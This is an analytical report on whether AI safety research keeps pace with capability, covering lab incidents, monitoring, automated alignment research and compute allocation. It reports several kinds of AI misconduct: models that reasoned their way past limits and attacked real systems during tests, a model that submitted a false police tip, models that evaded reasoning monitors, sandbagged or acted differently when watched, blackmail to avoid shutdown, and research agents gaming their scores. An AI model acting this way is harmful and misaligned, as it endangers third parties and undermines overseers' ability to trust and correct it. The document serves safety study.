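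Adding up the specific ways safety could hold a developer back gives a better estimate. Giving compute to safety research lowers scores by a fraction of a point at the share it now receives. Filters around the model lower some scores by more than that and remove certain dangerous abilities entirely. Pauses and delayed releases set a developer back by weeks. Together, these effects could decide which of two evenly matched companies is ahead in a given month, but they are far too small to explain the 26-point gap between Anthropic and the best models from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

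The estimate applies only to companies that are about as cautious as they are now. A developer that refused to train any model until it could show the model was safe might fall behind quickly and never catch up, whatever its budget. No frontier developer has tried this, so the table provides no measure of how large that gap would be.

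## Whether safety methods lag behind the models

A developer that refused to train a model until it could show the model was safe would need methods capable of showing that. It is harder to tell whether those methods are keeping up with the models than whether one company's model trails another's, because safety assurance has no common scales like those used to compare capability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews their developers' risk assessments, has measured how fast Anthropic's models improve. Since October 2025, the models have gained points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Nobody can calculate whether safety methods have sped up by as much, so people have to judge from partial signs,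 such as whether tests are still hard for the models, whether outside reviewers accept a company's safety arguments, and what goes wrong in practice.

These signs can mislead. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. The count rose because Anthropic searched harder, so the increase does not show whether the models had become worse.

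### Outgrown tests and disputed risk reports

Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This matters because companies tie precautions to capability thresholds, and a test that every new model passes can't show how far beyond it a model has gone. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

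METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had raised a more basic objection in May. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. The report drew on a survey of staff who used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

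METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research. The model was probably safe in this respect, but customers were already using it before there was good evidence of that. The problem doesn't affect everything Anthropic writes, since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on sabotage by the same model generally clear.

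In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but said it raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the decision. The change is weak evidence that the danger grew, but better evidence that the company had become less sure of its own assessments while its models were getting stronger.

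The same report revealed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely.

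Outside reviewers can correct such reports only as far as their access allows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

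### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

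At first Anthropic blamed the configuration mistake and said the models had apparently taken the real internet for a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting the evidence however let them continue, and pursued a narrow task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

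In a separate case, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. The attack failed. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so this case can't be blamed on a connection left open by accident. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the institute found the model kept going even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people.

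ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes a batch of smaller cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented sighting to a police tip form about an unsolved murder, but the form's spam filter caught it. Anthropic then cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need around 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such run. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, so two runs would have given a 96 percent chance of finding the problem. The behaviour was common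 in a rare situation that Anthropic had never tested, an exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within its permitted scope. Adding a test of that situation would have helped much more than running the existing tests more times.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning works less well for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

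These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show more about what it can do than what it tends to do. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company now also monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute.

The next model could be even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until nobody could follow how a model reached its answer, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

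Monitors can also fail when the reasoning is readable. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.

### Signs that safety methods are improving

Newer models do better in the situations where earlier models misbehaved. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. In a replay of the UK institute's incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. OpenAI reports that Astra is much harder to trick into answering forbidden requests than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

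Mythos 5 seems to be an outlier, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal after one bad model. But Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series. It also found that more alignment exercises in training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on, which suggests that the company's methods contributed to the improvement.

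Researchers are also learning where misbehaviour comes from. Developers train models on practice tasks that reward success, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks with such flaws. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several public models, did nothing as severe. This suggests a cause that developers can fix. However, flawed tasks may explain Mythos 5's recklessness better than they explain its biased reasoning, because Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning and saw no increase in it during training.

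Interpretability has begun to contribute as well. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 during its incident and found evidence, which it calls weak, that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. Monitoring has to detect such discrepancies when the model's written reasoning can't be trusted. So far, interpretability has helped more with making filters cheaper to run, through the use of probes, than with showing that a model is honest.

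### What a passed test shows

Suppose a model recognises a fraction $q$ of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate $r_t$ when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate $r_w$ when it thinks the situation is real. Testers then observe

$$r_{\text{observed}} = q\,r_t + (1-q)\,r_w.$$

If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then $r_t = 0$. The observed rate could then fall from 80 to 30 percent with no change in $r_w$, just because $q$ had risen from 0 to 62.5 percent. The model would look much safer in the developer's tests even though it behaved no better for customers.

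The bias can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If they would have stopped in a real environment, the 30 percent figure overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 broke into real systems, and it too repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are watched. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its August assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic still underrates the problem, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well under test.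 He also doubts the company's argument that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because it did not find the July incidents until OpenAI's disclosure led it to look.

A reduction in flags has a similar weakness. If OpenAI's flags depend partly on what Astra writes in its reasoning, and Astra writes fewer incriminating things, some of the drop could reflect worse detection. A monitor that caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's would report half as many cases for Astra even if the two models behaved identically. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other tests, so worse detection probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

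Tests also cover only the failures somebody has thought of. Anthropic has added the situations from its incidents to its pre-release checks, which should catch a repeat. But a year after the well-known experiments in which models blackmailed users to avoid being shut down, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported four new kinds of failure in simulations, including agents secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. Anthropic says that building tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use is still an open research problem.

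### Shortage of money, haste or missing knowledge

If safety methods lag because they lack funding, more money and staff would probably have prevented most of these failures. The table sorts the main ones by what seems to have caused them, though several had more than one cause.

| Failure | Main cause | Would more safety staff or money have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A partner left test environments open to the internet | missing checks | yes |
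| Anthropic reviewed only samples of most test records, after the fact | missing monitoring | yes |
| Weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats | missing checks | yes |
| Anthropic built training tasks faster than it could vet them | haste | partly |
| Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too confident | haste | little |
| Audits before release missed Mythos 5's recklessness | no known solution | not reliably |
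| A model's reasoning misled the monitor | no known solution | not reliably |
| Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor | no known solution | not reliably |

The first three failures support the funding explanation, but only in a limited sense. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Within weeks it had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, and in later tests its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents, so the methods were evidently within reach. Anthropic also had the people, since it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers, or roughly 3 percent of the staff it had in September, to security, reliability and privacy that spring. With more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, it had the money to check a network setting, but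 it had put its staff and attention elsewhere.

Outside evaluators may be short of money. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify every environment before use, have the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. A small nonprofit would need extra staff for this, and grants could pay for them.

Haste is harder to separate from underfunding. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Suppose a company builds 100 tasks a week and can vet 80. It can stop the backlog from growing by hiring 25 percent more reviewers or building 20 percent fewer tasks. Anthropic froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged over 10 percent of the tasks in use. Hiring would have helped too, but only while review capacity grew at least as fast as production.

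Part of the problem may be company culture, which a larger safety budget wouldn't necessarily change. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which he says that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to culture. His job gave him a good view of how OpenAI handled safety, but one person's account can't show how common the problem is.

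Lack of funding explains the last three failures least well. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5, its training data and a great deal of compute, but couldn't find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Some research on this problem has already worked, and money can pay for more, but nobody knows how much it would take. For Astra, OpenAI's own choices may matter as much as its research budget. If companies adopt designs that hide more of a model's reasoning because those designs are cheaper, safety researchers will face a harder problem than the one they were working on.

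According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, opinion about the company also divides over these causes. Someone who thinks AI safety mainly requires well-run operations and people who care can see Anthropic's failures as fixable, while someone who thinks the hard problems lie deeper has much less reason for optimism about any developer. The summer's incidents partly support both views, because better operations would have prevented most of the harm but would not have changed how the models reasoned.

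The International AI Safety Report 2026, which appeared before those incidents, judged that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. Later evidence mostly supports that judgement. Safety methods have improved, but developers still learned about some of the most serious behaviour from accidents.

McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, argues that the incidents were mainly failures of containment rather than a new kind of problem. He says the outcome of such cases still depends on the cybersecurity basics of the past three decades. Sophos sells security products, but the argument is good, and Anthropic itself believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If he is right, much of the lag is ordinary engineering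 work that companies have not yet done but can afford to do.

His argument works less well for the UK institute's test, where internet access was part of the design. Agents that book travel, write software or do research for customers need that access too. Developers can restrict what an agent may reach, but they can't isolate it completely and still sell its work, so they also have to know how it behaves online.

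## Whether AI systems doing safety research can close the lag

Safety methods lag partly because few people can do the research or supervise others who do it, and money can't produce experienced researchers quickly. But AI systems may soon be able to do much of the work. A safety team that wanted more research could then use more compute, and the shortage of people would prove temporary.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues make this case in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* for agents they built at Anthropic. They have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and think that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their agents cost about $22 an hour, including the computation for experiments. At that price, a tenth of the $710 million a year that Anthropic appears to spend on safety compute would buy 3.2 million hours of work, about as much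 as 1,600 people do in a year. This is more than twice the number of technical safety staff in the 2025 count, although an agent's hour of work is worth as much as a researcher's only on some tasks.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning Claude at least did large parts of it under close direction, but none was at level 5.

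According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. Claude was in effect grading itself, so an outside check would be useful. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the change. If much of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised all of it to that level.

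The index covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude leads. But safety received a larger share of compute in AI-directed research (12 percent) than in research overall (6 percent).

### The April experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on a real safety problem, how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the smarter system. The strong model learns from examples that the weak model has labelled, often wrongly. Researchers then measure how much of its own ability the strong model can still show.

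Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) measures this by the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right and the ceiling is 80 percent. A PGR of 0.23 then means a score of 64.6 percent, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4 percent.

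The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

People still chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the researchers.

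The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring, and some abused this, for example by changing the answer to a single question and seeing whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, an agent simply ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues admit they had not foreseen these tricks.

The best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and partly to code (0.47, still twice the human result). Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. The experiment used two small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

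Wen and colleagues report that the method tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a commercial model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial badly, but also say that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

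### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied similar agents to ten better-known problems: sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

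For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

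$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third scores 43 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 63 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

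Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while the human ideas closed an average of 20 percent. But the best human idea came much closer, and Claude's best method did only 20 percent better.

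Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treats this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those. The agents had about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of that many inflates the result. If chance varied the scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can find promising methods at a scale people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

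Human advice didn't help the agents much either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Good judgment about which ideas to try seems to matter less when a score quickly shows which ones work.

Another trial came closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the audit that produced the score, while the full training has to address many other problems. Sonnet 5 also started from a version that had already had some alignment training.

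### Research without a score

A study of open-ended research had much worse results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

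The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and spent less than half of their budget for running the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

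Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

The main agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen and colleagues, so the difference was mostly in the task. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data unlike a model's training data. Both questions are close to safety research.

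Stronger models have come out since, and judgment may improve with them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments that Anthropic picked because a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because the sample includes only researchers' bad choices, the increase shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

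### Why automation could widen the lag

Agents do best when a computer can score their results, and capability research has more problems of that kind. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and adjust, but alignment researchers can't safely let a model act in the world to find out whether it will do something terrible.

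Anthropic gives an example of how fast AI models can improve at crisp tasks. It asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Slow experiments are another obstacle. In 48 hours, an agent with one chip can test 96 methods if each test takes half an hour. But if a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days, the agent can't finish even one test in 48 hours. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

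Suppose that the split of compute stays the same and the output ratio starts at 4 to 1, as in the earlier production function with an elasticity of one half. What happens next depends on which kind of research speeds up more:

| | Capability output | Safety output | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 4 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Capability three times as fast, safety twice as fast | 12 | 2 | 6 to 1 |
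| Capability twice as fast, safety three times as fast | 8 | 3 | 2.7 to 1 |

In the middle row, the ratio gets worse by half even though safety research is twice as productive. If a new generation of models used to take 12 months, it now takes four, and in those four months safety researchers do work that used to take eight. In the last row, the ratio improves by a third.

A difference of this size could come from checking alone. Let $h$ be the fraction of the original work that people still have to do themselves, and suppose that agents do the rest ten times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

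$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/10}.$$

If people must still do 26 percent of capability research, AI agents would make it three times as fast. If people must do 44 percent of safety research, because more of its results need human judgment, agents would make it only twice as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make safety research only 2.3 times as fast.

The case for the last row is that safety research has a greater shortage of people than capability research, so it has more to gain when agents replace them. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR thinks AI doing research probably explains most of the roughly twofold acceleration in Anthropic's models since October 2025. In a separate METR survey (2026), people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by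 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated, and its own staff gave the lowest. Neither the acceleration estimate nor the survey separates safety research from capability research.

### Whether companies would assign the compute

An $18,000 experiment is cheap for any AI company, and several of the ten failures, such as hallucination and prompt injection, bother paying customers. Companies will probably automate research on those failures without outside pressure. Tests on large models or over long periods cost far more, and they use chips that agents could otherwise use to make the next model more capable. Automation raises the return on both safety and capability research, so companies still have commercial reasons to prefer capability.

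Automating research could even reduce safety's share of it, because safety work has relied more on people and less on chips than capability work. Suppose a company's safety teams have 15 percent of its researchers and 6 percent of its research compute. If agents take over the researchers' work and management divides the agents in the same proportion as other compute, safety's share of the labour falls from 15 to 6 percent. Anthropic's 12 percent figure suggests that safety can get more than its usual share of agents, but it covers only one week.

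Outside organisations could pay for research agents themselves. At $22 an hour, a $10 million grant would buy about 450,000 hours of agent time, and Chen and colleagues have published their system for others to use. This would ease nonprofits' staff shortages but would not give them access to unreleased models. Nonprofits would also depend on AI companies to sell them good research agents.

### Whether the results can be trusted

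A misaligned agent might sabotage safety research, for instance by hiding a flaw in its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside and argue that automated research could mislead people even if no agent intended it to. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested what the test is for.

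Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose three studies each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If their errors all come from the same mistaken assumption, the chance is still 10 percent. A company that treats such studies as independent will be far too confident, even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

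Errors could add up if each generation of models helps decide whether the next one is safe. If each decision has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance of ten correct decisions in a row is about 60 percent. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has given a similar warning that alignment flaws which are uncommon today might build up as models create their successors, until people understand the models too poorly to stay in control.

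In their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and their agents readily gave up attractive claims that the data didn't support. But one agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal would. An agent that made the same mistake while looking for hidden goals in a dangerous model could declare the model safe.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. But the count includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. Newer models such as OpenAI's Astra reveal less in their written reasoning.

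People can't close the gap by reading everything AI agents produce. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

People need to trust an AI agent less when they can check its results. A developer can test an agent's training method on benchmarks that the agent never saw, whatever the agent's motives, though the method could still introduce a flaw that no benchmark covers. A judgment that a model is safe enough to release is much harder to check, so people have more reason to keep making that judgment themselves.

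Developers could also use an older model that they have studied for longer to do safety research, much as Sonnet 5 worked on Opus 4.8. That would reduce the risk that a new model sabotages the work. But Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as the model it was training, and a much weaker model might miss important flaws. If developers meanwhile used their newest model for capability research, their safety research would fall further behind.

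## How much compute to move to safety research, and who gives it up

As AI agents do more research, safety research depends more on the compute that companies give it. Any extra compute for safety has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

### Shares, time and taxes

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project proposed a more detailed plan in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which they put together in about a week and call tentative. The US government would require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, either inside the company or at a nonprofit. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

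The group is confident that strict limits make sense from about the time AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. Before then, it recommends a trial that reserves a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research.

The third and the quarter can't be compared directly because the two proposals use different totals. To make them comparable, the table treats the share of budgets as a share of compute. For Bengio and colleagues, it also assumes that safety and capability research together take 55 percent of a company's compute, as in Gan's example.

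| | Safety's share of research compute | Safety's share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, one week of July 2026 | 6% | about 4% |
| Gan's starting point | 9% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | 18% |
| AI Futures Project | 83% | 25% |

Both proposals would grow with a company's compute, unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of what it had secured by 2023.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous agents from the weaker models of that time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the extra time for better operations,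 alignment, interpretability and testing. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, similarly argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, and that automated alignment research helps but doesn't remove that need.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing in general. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time to use the chips they have, but doesn't by itself give them more chips.

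A tax could also pay for safety research. In a 2025 paper about how much to spend on AI's existential risk, the economist Charles Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund such work. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of around $730 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to chips, a 1 percent tax on them would raise about $3.7 billion, or twice the outside grants expected for the year. Customers and capability research would both bear the cost, since both use the chips. But a government that gave the money to outside organisations would face the same shortage of experienced researchers and access to models as philanthropists do.

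### A company with three uses for its chips

In a November 2026 preprint, Gan tries to work out whether a company gives up less by taking compute for safety research from capability research or from serving customers. He models one company during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do all of its programming and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

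Capability advances at a pace of

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2},$$

where $F$ is the level of capability, $x$ is the share of compute in capability research, and $K$ is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The factor $\phi$ rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better models do research faster.

Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to 71 percent at any given level of capability and date. The takeoff period grows from 18 months to 22.1, rather than the 25.5 that a constant 71 percent pace would give, because the slower company has more chips when it reaches the later stages. The limits proposed by the AI Futures Project would slow progress more. Capability research would get 5 percent, and the group assumes that safety research would help capability about as much as another 5 percent. By Gan's equation, going from 50 percent to this combined 10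 percent cuts the pace to $\sqrt{1/5}$, or 45 percent.

Meanwhile, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, at a monthly rate of

$$\dot S = 0.086 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the safety share. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since researchers also learn from watching models that are already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about 21 percent.

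The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

$$\lambda = (h + k\dot F)\,e^{-S}.$$

The term $h$ is state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous model is in use. A company that stays at the same capability level for two months runs twice the state risk of one month. The term $k\dot F$ is step risk, which comes from each increase in capability. Slowing down spreads the step risk over more months without changing the total, but it adds state risk. Knowledge reduces both risks, and at the starting safety share, eight months of learning halves them from then on.

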